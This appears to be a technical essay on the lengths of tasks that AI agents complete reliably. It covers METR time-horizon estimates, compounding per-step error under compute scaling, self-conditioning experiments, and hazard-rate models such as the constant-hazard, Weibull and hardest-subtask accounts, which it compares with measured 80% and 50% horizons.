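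With effective compute growing 11.5-fold a year and an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178, the MIT formula predicts that the horizon doubles every 19 to 22 months. METR's original estimate was about seven months. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the formula predicts three- or fourfold growth in the horizon, but METR's estimates grew about 180-fold. Fogelson and colleagues are right that a power law in error and exponential growth in compute together give an exponential horizon, but the exponent for ordinary text is far too small to explain how fast the horizon has grown.

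For task length to double every seven months, per-step error would have to fall as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.5. The more recent doubling time of 3.6 months would require an exponent of about 0.95. Either errors on the steps of real tasks fall much faster with compute than the loss does, or much of the growth in task length came from something else, such as reinforcement learning, longer reasoning when the model is used, or better recovery from mistakes.

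### Does per-step success rise at least linearly?

In a comment on *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, Nostalgebraist conjectured that faster-than-linear growth in inputs had made one-step success rise at least linearly with time. Inputs probably did grow that fast over several years, but whether this made one-step success rise at least linearly depends on how accuracy responds to inputs.

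Under the MIT formula with exponentially growing compute, accuracy rises at an increasing rate until it reaches 37%, then at a decreasing rate. If the log-odds of success rise linearly instead, the slowdown starts at 50%. So the conjecture could hold for steps that models usually get wrong. But a 50% horizon of more than one step requires per-step success above 50%, so if either curve is right, the growth of per-step success has been slowing wherever models have reached such a horizon.

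The conjecture holds at high accuracy if accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the input and the input grows exponentially. If the input grows only as a polynomial, such as the square or cube of time, $p$ rises with the logarithm of time.

The horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error, which also lets us work out the horizon for the other responses. If the log-odds of success are linear in log input, the odds are a power of the input, and the horizon is proportional to the odds when $p$ is high. If the error is $\kappa C^{-\alpha}$, the horizon is proportional to $C^{\alpha}$. If the error has a floor $\varepsilon$, it is $\varepsilon + \kappa C^{-\alpha}$, and the horizon can't exceed $0.69/\varepsilon$. The table gives the horizon over calendar time for high per-step success, where $g$ is the yearly growth factor of the input and $m$ is the power of time in the polynomial case.

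| Response to the input | Exponential input, $C \propto g^{t}$ | Polynomial input, $C \propto t^{m}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy log-linear in input | Faster than exponential, infinite at a finite date | Slower than exponential at first, still infinite at a finite but later date |
| Log-odds linear in log input, slope $b$ | Exponential, proportional to $g^{bt}$ | Polynomial, proportional to $t^{mb}$ |
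| Power-law error, exponent $\alpha$ | Exponential, proportional to $g^{\alpha t}$ | Polynomial, proportional to $t^{m\alpha}$ |
| Power-law error with floor $\varepsilon$ | Exponential at first, then levels off at $0.69/\varepsilon$ | Polynomial at first, then levels off at $0.69/\varepsilon$ |

An invented example shows how much these paths diverge. All of them start at 90% per-step success, a horizon of 6.6 steps. The exponential input grows tenfold each year, while the polynomial input is $(1+t)^3$ times its starting value after $t$ years, so it grows eightfold in the first year. Each tenfold increase in the input adds two percentage points to per-step success in the log-linear case, doubles the odds of success in the log-odds case, and halves the error in the power-law case. In the last row, it halves only the part of the error above a floor of 0.5%.

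| Response | Exponential, year 4 | Exponential, year 10 | Polynomial, year 4 | Polynomial, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy log-linear | 34 | infinite since year 5 | 12 | 18 |
| Log-odds linear | 100 | 6,400 | 27 | 55 |
| Power-law error | 111 | 7,100 | 29 | 60 |
| Power-law error with floor | 63 | 136 | 25 | 43 |

When inputs grow polynomially, the horizon doesn't grow exponentially in any of the cases, even if input growth is faster than linear. If the input grows with the cube of time and error follows a power law, the horizon is 29 steps after four years and only 60 after ten, so its doubling time keeps getting longer. With the exponents from the loss laws, the input would have to grow with roughly the sixth power of time for the horizon to grow even linearly. For nostalgebraist's explanation to work, inputs must grow exponentially, as compute has.

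Steady exponential growth in task length doesn't require a linear rise in $p$ either, since the gains in accuracy shrink in both of the cases that produce such growth. A linear rise also couldn't last. If each tenfold increase in effective compute added five percentage points, a model whose effective compute grew by a factor of 11.5 each year would go from 90% to 100% in under two years.

### What an error floor would do

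An error floor would be hard to notice in advance. In the example above, the horizon under exponential input after two years is 27 steps without the floor and 24 with it, and measurement error could easily hide that difference. By year 10, the horizon with the floor is about one-fiftieth as long as without it. A falling elasticity of the horizon to compute is a better early sign. With a floor, this elasticity equals $\alpha$ times the reducible share of the error, so it has halved by the time the floor accounts for half of the mistakes.

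The irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula exists because text can continue in many acceptable ways. A model that picks one of them hasn't made a mistake, so this loss doesn't set a minimum for task error. Such a minimum would have to come from something like ambiguous instructions, missing information or unreliable tools.

Existing fits barely constrain the size of the error floor. Krajewski and colleagues leave it out of their main formula because a perfect model could in theory score 100%. They add a ceiling on accuracy only in an appendix, to allow for mislabelled and ambiguous questions. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025), which studies efficient methods of adapting trained models to particular tasks, includes a floor in its error law. The fitted ceilings on accuracy were near the maximum, within uncertainty. But an uncertainty of one percentage point matters greatly here, because a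 ceiling of 99% would limit the 50% horizon to 69 steps, while a ceiling of 99.99% would allow nearly 7,000.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the length of task a system can complete has no upper limit as long as the per-step error can keep falling. The same improvement can therefore look like stagnation when measured by accuracy and rapid progress when measured by task length. Fogelson and colleagues built their paper around this distinction because it affects whether developers with small budgets will catch up with the richest ones.

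Fogelson and colleagues compare a leading developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with a developer whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. The paper calls a performance measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers on that measure eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. It proves that every bounded measure is meek, provided that more compute never lowers performance. An unbounded measure can be meek too, but only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given some regularity in its growth). A measure that grows as a power law in compute grows much faster than that, so it is mighty.

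With the growth rates above, the constant-budget developer's effective compute grows by a factor of 3.8 a year, which is about 55% of the leader's pace on a logarithmic scale. If the leader's horizon doubles every seven months, the other developer's doubles about every 13 months, and the gap between their horizons widens without limit. On a task of fixed length, say four hours, both developers' success rates approach 100%, so the gap between those rates peaks and then closes.

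Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice with two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants the code written between checks to be correct, so the benefit from better models has a limit. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at an acceptable failure rate, and keeps benefiting as models improve. Similarly, chess programs can keep getting stronger relative to each other, but a program on a cheap phone has long been enough for anyone who only wants to beat human champions.

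This argument assumes that the error has no floor. If it does, the horizon is also bounded and, by the paper's theorem, is a meek measure, so the developer with a constant budget would eventually reach the same maximum horizon as the leader.

### Ord's scaling paradox

In "The Scaling Paradox", published by Forethought, Ord argues that the loss laws imply very poor returns, even though the AI progress they inspired has been impressive. He points out that in the 2020 formula, the compute required rises with the twentieth power of the improvement in loss, so halving the loss takes a million times more compute. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if its compute requirements grew this fast. GPT-3 used about 70 times more compute than GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times more than GPT-3. Ord argues that in most fields, needing such an increase for a visible improvement would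 count as failure to scale.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses the chart OpenAI used to introduce o1, which plots accuracy on a mathematics competition against compute on a logarithmic axis. Each equal step up the chart takes several times as much compute as the last, although the line looks like steady progress.

Those who make the case for long tasks reply that loss and short-test accuracy are the wrong measures. Total loss especially understates improvement, because most of a good model's loss is irreducible. This fixed floor makes total loss fall more slowly than a power law at high compute, even when the reducible part follows one. Ord cites the slowdown as a reason to consider the Chinchilla results even worse than the earlier ones. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 to 90 times more compute, while halving the total loss was said to take a million times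 more. If the per-step error falls in proportion to the reducible loss, each halving also doubles the horizon.

Changing the measure answers only part of Ord's argument. It removes the impression that progress is about to stop, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed. If each doubling of the horizon takes 49 times as much compute, the compute per step of horizon rises about 25-fold each time. Returns diminish in this sense whenever the exponent is below one. Ord allows that scaling could still pay, because financial returns might grow much faster than technical measures of quality and cover the cost of the next training run.

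Ord also differs from Fogelson and colleagues on how better algorithms affect scaling. He treats algorithmic progress as a threefold cut in cost each year that leaves the scaling relation unchanged. Fogelson and colleagues cite 2025 work, by several of the same authors, which found that much algorithmic progress depends on scale and raises the exponent. If the exponent rose from 0.155 to 0.2, each halving of the error would take 32 times as much compute instead of about 90 times, and the difference would compound over successive halvings.

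## Experiments that measure per-step accuracy over long tasks

The compounding formula assumes that a model is as reliable on its hundredth step as on its first. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, which they released in 2025 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2026.

### The running-sum task

The model starts with a dictionary that pairs 100 five-letter English words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. In each turn it receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first word is worth 5 and the second is worth -4, the correct replies are 5 and then 1.

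The task requires no planning, because the words in each turn determine what to do next. It also requires no knowledge beyond simple addition, since the dictionary contains every value. Sinha and colleagues drew new numbers for each run, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers. Any failure is therefore a failure to carry out a procedure that the model already had in full.

Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates the total correctly at a given step, starting from whatever total it last reported. A wrong total at step 10 therefore doesn't by itself make step 11 an error. Turn accuracy is the same measure for a whole turn, which may contain several steps. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far, and it determines the horizon.

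Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model's task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns.

With one step per turn, a horizon of 15 corresponds to an average error of about 4.5% per step. The near-perfect accuracy on first steps is only weak evidence that the error rate grew during the run, because even 100 correct answers out of 100 would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3.6%. Turn accuracy also declined as the runs went on, which is better evidence.

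Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even when smaller ones were already almost perfect on the first step. Sinha and colleagues chose not to fit a scaling law to only four model sizes, so their results give the direction of the effect but no exponent.

When tested on the parts of a step separately, models were almost perfect over long runs at looking up a number or adding two numbers. They gradually became less reliable at adding supplied numbers to a running total, and did worse still when they also had to look up each number. Most of the errors seem to come from keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

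### Self-conditioning

Step accuracy could fall because the text in the model's context gets longer, or because that text contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that all of them were correct in some runs and a fixed share were wrong in others. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, when the history was about equally long in every version.

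With a fully correct history, smaller models still lost accuracy by turn 100, but larger models lost less. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of mistakes in the history rose, even in the very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

A likely explanation is that developers first train language models to predict the most probable continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong answers probably continues with another. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, so there is little reason to expect size alone to fix the problem.

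Qwen3's thinking models, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer rather than a plausible continuation. The test also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they could approach each turn afresh.

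Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when asked to reason step by step and given worked reasoning for the earlier turns. When models were asked to recheck their totals, Gemma3 improved at first but ran out of context sooner, while the Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes in the recheck. Keeping only the most recent turns in context helped considerably, but that works here because the last total contains everything the model needs.

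Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of failures resembled it on GAIA, a test of general assistance, 33% on the shopping test WebShop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These figures are rough, since an agent may repeat a mistake because earlier mistakes influenced it or because it never knew how to do that part of the task.

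### How far thinking models get

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words in a single turn and searched for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't add up more than six words at that accuracy. The table shows the results for four thinking models from 2025, along with the per-step error that the compounding formula implies.

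| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied per-step error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

Each frontier model had only 20 to 50 runs, so the small difference between Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5's fivefold lead is less likely to be due to chance. All four models would probably score above 99.8% on a test of single steps, so such a test would barely distinguish them.

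A model could in principle add a whole list in parallel, so success in a single turn doesn't prove that it can carry out thousands of steps in sequence. Sinha and colleagues also tested chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but managed considerably longer chains with it. In the multi-turn experiments, a model can't add the whole list in parallel, because it receives each word only after answering the previous turn.

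Pai and Xian (2026) tested a longer sequential procedure in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a standard 32-character fingerprint of a message, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to copy four large numbers correctly from call to call.

On the main provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs produced none, although some of these were aborted development runs. These results imply an error rate of about 0.24% per call if we ignore those 71 runs and 0.8% if we count them all as failures.

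Success collapsed when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Sinha and colleagues also removed it, but their thinking models still did well. The tasks may explain the difference. Sinha and colleagues used a running sum, where the model needs only the last answer to take the next step. In Pai and Xian's MD5 procedure, the model must also keep track of where it is in the 64 rounds. But the two studies also used different models, which could account for some or all of the difference.

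### What a changing error rate does to the formula

If the first mistake makes the task fail, self-conditioning cannot shorten the horizon, because it starts only after that mistake. The $p$ in the compounding formula should therefore be the chance of getting the next step right when every earlier step was right. Average step accuracy late in a run is lower because it includes runs that have already failed, so using it as $p$ would underestimate the horizon.

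Self-conditioning matters more when mistakes can be repaired, as they often can in real work, because an agent that has just made an error becomes more likely to make another when it should be fixing the first. The running-sum experiments give no credit for repairs, so they don't measure how much self-conditioning reduces success on tasks where mistakes can be repaired.

What does shorten the horizon is an error rate that rises even after a clean start. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the chance of an error at step $i$ after a clean run so far, then

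$$P(\text{success on } k \text{ steps}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-\varepsilon_i) \approx e^{-(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_k)}$$

The 50% horizon $H$ is the number of steps at which these errors add up to about 0.69. If the error grows linearly, $\varepsilon_i = a + bi$, then approximately $aH + bH^2/2 = 0.69$.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) fits this kind of curve to puzzles in which a model must find a sequence of moves from one arrangement to another. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and under 10% of those that needed more than 50. If its error rate per move had stayed constant at the level implied by the first figure, GPT-4o would have solved 47% at 30 moves and 29% at 50.

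The fitted error starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step, which gives a horizon of 22 steps. A constant 2% error would give 34. Halving only the starting error would lengthen the horizon to 28 steps, and halving both the starting error and its growth would lengthen it to 36. Both gains are well short of the doubling that the constant-error formula predicts.

When the rising part dominates, the horizon is proportional to $1/\sqrt{b}$, so doubling the horizon requires halving the error twice instead of once. Task length could still grow exponentially over calendar time, but its doubling time would be twice as long. This would weaken the link between compute and the horizon that Fogelson and colleagues derive from the constant-error formula.

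The fitted numbers may be unreliable because Guo and colleagues estimated them from overall success rates and didn't measure the error after each clean start. They also counted the minimum number of moves in a solution, but a model may write a longer chain. If the number of extra moves grows with puzzle depth, accuracy would fall faster than the formula predicts, even with a constant error rate per move.

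### Whether the error rises on other tasks

Several studies report that errors accumulate faster than a constant per-step error rate would predict. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found this on repetitive tasks with fixed answers, where the effect typically began between 10 and 300 items. Tasks of this length are far too short to fill a modern model's context window, so running out of context can't be the cause.

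In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a curve that assumes a constant error rate fit best for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so the average would have fallen as more runs went wrong even if the chance of a first mistake at each step had stayed constant, and the drop doesn't show that this chance rose.

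In a more informative task from the same paper, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting them one at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight links. If its error rate per step were constant, it would have succeeded in about 76% of runs with sixteen links, but it succeeded in only 13%. Although each measured rate seems to be based on about 15 runs, this gap is too large to be due to chance. The paper's projections for longer tasks are less useful because they don't follow from its formula. At the paper's average reliability of 61% per step, the formula gives a 2% success rate over eight steps, not the 42% the paper projects.

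*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also found that shortening the context made success fall faster as tasks got longer, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that shortening it helped. Both could be right, because shortening the context removes old mistakes but also information that the model may still need.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) recorded different kinds of error separately over 400 steps. For each record in a ledger, a model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers, and recognise codes that had appeared before. Qwen3-8B with thinking off never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps, but its rate of first errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

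Some of that rise came from harder steps, because a code from 300 steps earlier can reappear only late in a run. When a code reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed it no more often in the second half of a run than in the first. But it mistook new codes for old ones more often, once in 3,860 cases in the first half and 39 times in 3,740 in the second.

The counter had always been correct before, but it went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step. In a separate test, he changed the counter to a value ten too high, and the model continued from the wrong value in every run. A reminder of the correct value before each message fixed this within two steps. The per-step error thus depends on what else is in the context, which for real agents includes files, search results and error messages.

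The stable error rate in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* is consistent with this, because each step went to a separate agent with a short context, which removes both self-conditioning and the difficulty of handling a long history. *LEAD* (2026) similarly found that isolating steps stabilised execution more than cutting old text from the context did. A developer can therefore keep the error rate closer to constant by dividing up the work, if a person or system can identify the steps in advance.

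*Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that models that assume a constant error rate are too pessimistic about long texts. In its two-rate model, most errors occur at a small number of key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the text. This may well be true of prose, but it describes a running sum poorly, because every step is another chance to make a mistake that makes the total wrong.

### Does a larger model make fewer errors per step?

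Serval's experiments used the same range of Qwen3 sizes as Sinha and colleagues did. After step 173, the rate of first errors in recognising repeated codes was 1.3% per step for the model with 8 billion parameters, 0.16% for 14 billion and 0.046% for 32 billion. The fourfold increase in parameters from the smallest to the largest of these models cut the error rate about 28-fold. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent for model size, the same increase would cut the part of the reducible loss that depends on model size by a factor of only 1.6.

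The last figure is based on only two errors, but even its upper bound of 0.14% would be a ninefold reduction. So errors on a particular kind of step can fall much faster than the loss, which is one possible explanation for the rapid growth in task horizons.

The results for whole runs were less encouraging. Large gains on one component don't help much once another component causes most of the failures. In preliminary sets of ten runs per model, the median first error came at about step 32 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 148 for 8 billion, 173 for 14 billion and 101 for 32 billion.

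In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) found much smaller benefits from model size in tests at NVIDIA. Models had to transform long lists of records with thinking off or at its lowest setting. As input and output together grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the share of records that Qwen3.5's 122-billion-parameter model transformed correctly fell from 88% to 44%. The 35-billion-parameter model scored only three percentage points lower at the longest length.

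The larger model still got 95% of arithmetic records right at that length, but only 23% of sorting records and 17% of table entries. In the sorting task, models often produced correctly sorted lists of the wrong identifiers, which suggests that they could sort but lost track of their position in the input. Some of the measured loss comes from the scoring, because when records aren't numbered, omitting one can make all the later ones count as wrong.

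The larger Qwen3.5 model completed 11 of 240 documents without error, and the smaller one completed 2. If each record independently had a 44% chance of being right, a document with hundreds of records would essentially never be perfect. The errors must have been concentrated in certain documents, so an average $p$ across easy and hard settings does not reliably predict success in any one setting.

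Other comparisons also give no consistent exponent for model size. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* found that fairly small models without reasoning made errors on isolated steps about as often as more advanced reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025), larger models were better at single steps of a rule-based procedure but still failed over many steps unless the prompt told them to write out intermediate results. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, treats it as an open question whether reliability over long tasks improves with scale at all.

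### From controlled tasks to real ones

The running-sum task has one correct answer at each step, while real tasks often allow several workable plans and a choice between easier and harder actions. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their test as necessary but not sufficient for reliable work on long tasks.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested more recent models on data analysis over many turns. Errors specific to long interactions accounted for 52% of failed turns for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi K2.6. Most often, a wrong intermediate result carried over into later turns. This resembles Serval's corrupted counter more than it resembles self-conditioning, because the model may perform each later step correctly on the wrong data.

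Per-step error is difficult to measure when the number of steps is not fixed, because mistakes change how many steps a run takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a task that needs twenty operations but takes eighty because of repeated failures. If researchers compare long runs with short ones, the long runs will contain more errors partly because errors made them long. Controlled tasks avoid this problem by fixing the number of steps beforehand.

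## Whether real tasks fail like a chain of independent steps

Software and research tasks aren't divided into discrete steps, so researchers can test the compounding formula on METR's data only through the shape of the curve relating success on a task to how long the task takes humans. Four accounts of that shape have appeared since 2025. They nearly agree about tasks close to the 50% horizon but disagree about much shorter and much longer ones. Some also disagree about how far the horizon moves when errors become rarer.

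### A constant hazard in human time

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding formula to minutes of human work instead of steps. He supposed that an agent that has succeeded so far has the same chance of a fatal error in every further minute. This gives a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, and success falls as

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/h}$$

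where $t$ is the human time for the task and $h$ is the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so $h$ is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why it can't manage a two-day task by doing a one-day task twice.

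The formula gives the same answer however we divide the task, so we don't have to choose an arbitrary step size. For example, six 10-minute subtasks in a row are as risky as one 60-minute task. But the formula holds only if every minute of human work is equally risky for the agent.

Ord drew his constant-hazard curve over METR's data for six agents and judged that it fit about as well as METR's own curve. He preferred his because it has one adjustable number instead of two. If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, as with steps. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A constant hazard would also explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days, because halving the hazard doubles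 both.

People didn't fit the formula. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would then imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but theirs was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes, or that pooling results from people of different ability had flattened the curve.

### A hazard that falls with length

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted the METR data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for risks that change over time:

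$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

Here $k$ is a shape parameter, not the number of steps. At $k=1$, this is Ord's half-life formula. When $k$ is below 1, the hazard falls in proportion to $t^{k-1}$ as tasks get longer. At $k=0.6$, it falls by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

In February, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He based this on Hamilton's estimates of $k$, which were significantly below 1 for every AI model. He gave little weight to the fit alone, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

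Ord describes the estimates of $k$ for AI as clustering around 0.6, against about 0.37 for people. The AI estimates are more spread out than that suggests. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range for state-of-the-art models as 0.6 to 0.9, and the two ends imply quite different success rates on tasks much shorter or longer than a model's horizon. With a constant hazard, a model with a four-hour horizon fails 0.3% of one-minute tasks and completes 6% of 16-hour tasks. With $k=0.9$ the figures are 0.5% and 9%, and with $k=0.6$ they are 2.6% and 20%.

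Better models had a lower hazard at all lengths, but their $k$ was not noticeably different, so the whole curve stretches without changing shape.

### The hardest subtask

Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, proposed a different mechanism. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is also more likely to include an unusually hard one, and Hilton treats the hardest subtask as the only one that counts. Suppose we draw $n_{\text{task}}$ random numbers for the task and $n_{\text{model}}$ from the same distribution for the AI model, which succeeds if the largest number overall is one of its own. Every draw is equally likely to be the largest, so

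$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{n_{\text{model}}}{n_{\text{model}}+n_{\text{task}}} = \frac{1}{1+n_{\text{task}}/n_{\text{model}}}$$

In a Bradley–Terry model of a contest, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' strengths, as they do here. If $n_{\text{task}}$ is proportional to human time, this model is METR's logistic curve with the slope $\beta$ fixed at 1, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

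Hilton checked the prediction by extracting $\beta$ from METR's fits. It averaged 0.86 across 14 AI models, ranging from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for a version of GPT-3.5. For people it was 0.56. Hilton expected values a little below 1 because errors in the measured human times flatten the curve. A penalty term in METR's fitting code at the time also made all the curves slightly too shallow, as Alexander Barry explains in a March 2026 research note for METR.

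Hilton's account also implies that $\beta$ should be similar for all AI models, which has decent support. Barry found that one shared slope predicted results on unseen task families better than a separate slope for each model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same on almost all of their measures. Barry's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 under the shared slope imply a $\beta$ of about 0.84. But the models all attempted the same tasks, so anything that flattens the curve for one model probably flattens it for the others, whether or not the hardest subtask decides the outcome.

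Ord liked the idea but found it odd to compare only the two largest draws. He would instead model the agent as attempting the subtasks one by one, each with its own random chance of success. If all the chances are equal, this gives his half-life formula. At the other extreme, a single hard subtask determines whether the agent completes the task.

### A sum of surprisals

Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, gives something close to this general version. Let $P_i$ be the chance of doing step $i$ well enough, given that the earlier steps went well enough. The surprisal of the step is $-\ln P_i$, which is near zero for a safe step and 0.69 for a coin flip. Then

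$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} (-\ln P_i)\right)$$

This holds for any sequence of steps, so it predicts nothing by itself. The predictions come from Ududec's further assumption that the sum grows roughly as a power of the number of steps, $n^{\alpha}$, with limited noise. If the number of steps is proportional to the time a human takes, the result is the Weibull curve with $\alpha$ in place of $k$. Unlike Hamilton's fit, Ududec's includes an effect for each task, so one hour-long task can be riskier than another.

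Ududec tried to explain patterns in METR's residuals, the differences between observed and predicted success. When he correlated the residuals of different AI models, he found blocks, meaning that groups of models did unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. These blocks disappeared under his own fit, but blocks between tasks remained, and he did not know why. One plausible reason is that METR's suite contains families of similar tasks. The improvement shows that something was missing from METR's curve, but it is weak evidence that agents fail step by step, because a curve with task effects and no steps might remove the same blocks.

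### Comparing 80% and 50% horizons

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is a convenient test because METR publishes both. The Decoder's report *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 on the older task suite, which were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The table shows the 80% horizon that each account predicts from the 50% figure.

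| Account | Ratio of 80% to 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 | Ratio of 99% to 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.32 | 93 minutes | 1/69 |
| Weibull, $k=0.9$ | 0.28 | 82 minutes | 1/110 |
| Hardest subtask | 0.25 | 72 minutes | 1/99 |
| Weibull, $k=0.6$ | 0.15 | 44 minutes | 1/1,160 |
| METR's estimate | 0.09 | 27 minutes | |

In general the Weibull ratio is $0.322^{1/k}$, and Ududec's account gives the same with $\alpha$ as the exponent. All the predictions are too high. Matching the measured pair would require $k$ to be 0.48, or METR's $\beta$ to be 0.58, close to the human value. For this reason, Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like $k$, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other AI models.

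In a note, Barry suggests that the pair of 50% and 80% horizons is misleading. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. If the curve predicts 99.9% on a group of tasks and the model scores 90%, fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. The suite contains no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it has little data on long tasks to counteract this effect.

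Barry measured the effect on Opus 4.6 by marking every task under 15 minutes as passed and leaving its results on longer tasks unchanged. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it now passed more tasks, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about a tenth to more than a fifth.

Refitting the older data also changes the estimates for Opus 4.5. With slightly different rules about which tasks to include and almost no penalty term, Zhao estimates a 50% horizon of 132 minutes and a slope that puts the 80% horizon at about 33 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore 0.25, as Hilton predicts. The 80% horizon hardly changed between the two analyses, while the 50% horizon fell by more than half. METR had itself said that the upper limit of its interval, over 20 hours, was probably noise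 from limited data.

The ratio varies with the task suite even for the same AI model. Zhao's slopes for GPT-5 imply a ratio of 0.29 on the older suite and 0.17 on the newer one, which has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). The ratio ranges from 0.21 to 0.29 across the five strongest models on the older suite, and from 0.10 to 0.25 across the ten strongest on the newer suite. The three lowest values on the newer suite belong to the three models with the longest horizons, as we would expect if the curve were least reliable near the end of the suite.

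None of these 15 ratios reaches 0.32, so a single constant hazard across the whole suite looks wrong. Hilton's 0.25 fits better, especially on the older suite. But errors in the human times also lower the ratio. Barry estimates that one person's time is within about a factor of three of the true length in 80% of cases, and that researchers' guesses are within a factor of four equally often. When he adjusted Opus 4.6's Weibull fit for this noise, its 50% horizon fell by 39%, its 80% horizon rose by 9%, and the implied $k$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.66. The adjustment is very uncertain, but it shows that errors in measuring task length can produce part of the apparent decline in hazard.

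### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

A falling hazard can mean that an agent becomes safer as it works, perhaps because it has understood the problem, but it can also arise when no run becomes safer. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. The hazard measured across all the tasks would still fall over time.

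The average success rate across both kinds of task is 80% at 40 minutes, 50% at three hours and 30% at 12 hours. A constant hazard with a three-hour half-life would give only 6% at 12 hours. The average hazard falls from 0.37 per hour at the start to 0.06 at six hours, because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind. Fitting a Weibull curve to the 80% and 50% horizons would give a $k$ of about 0.75.

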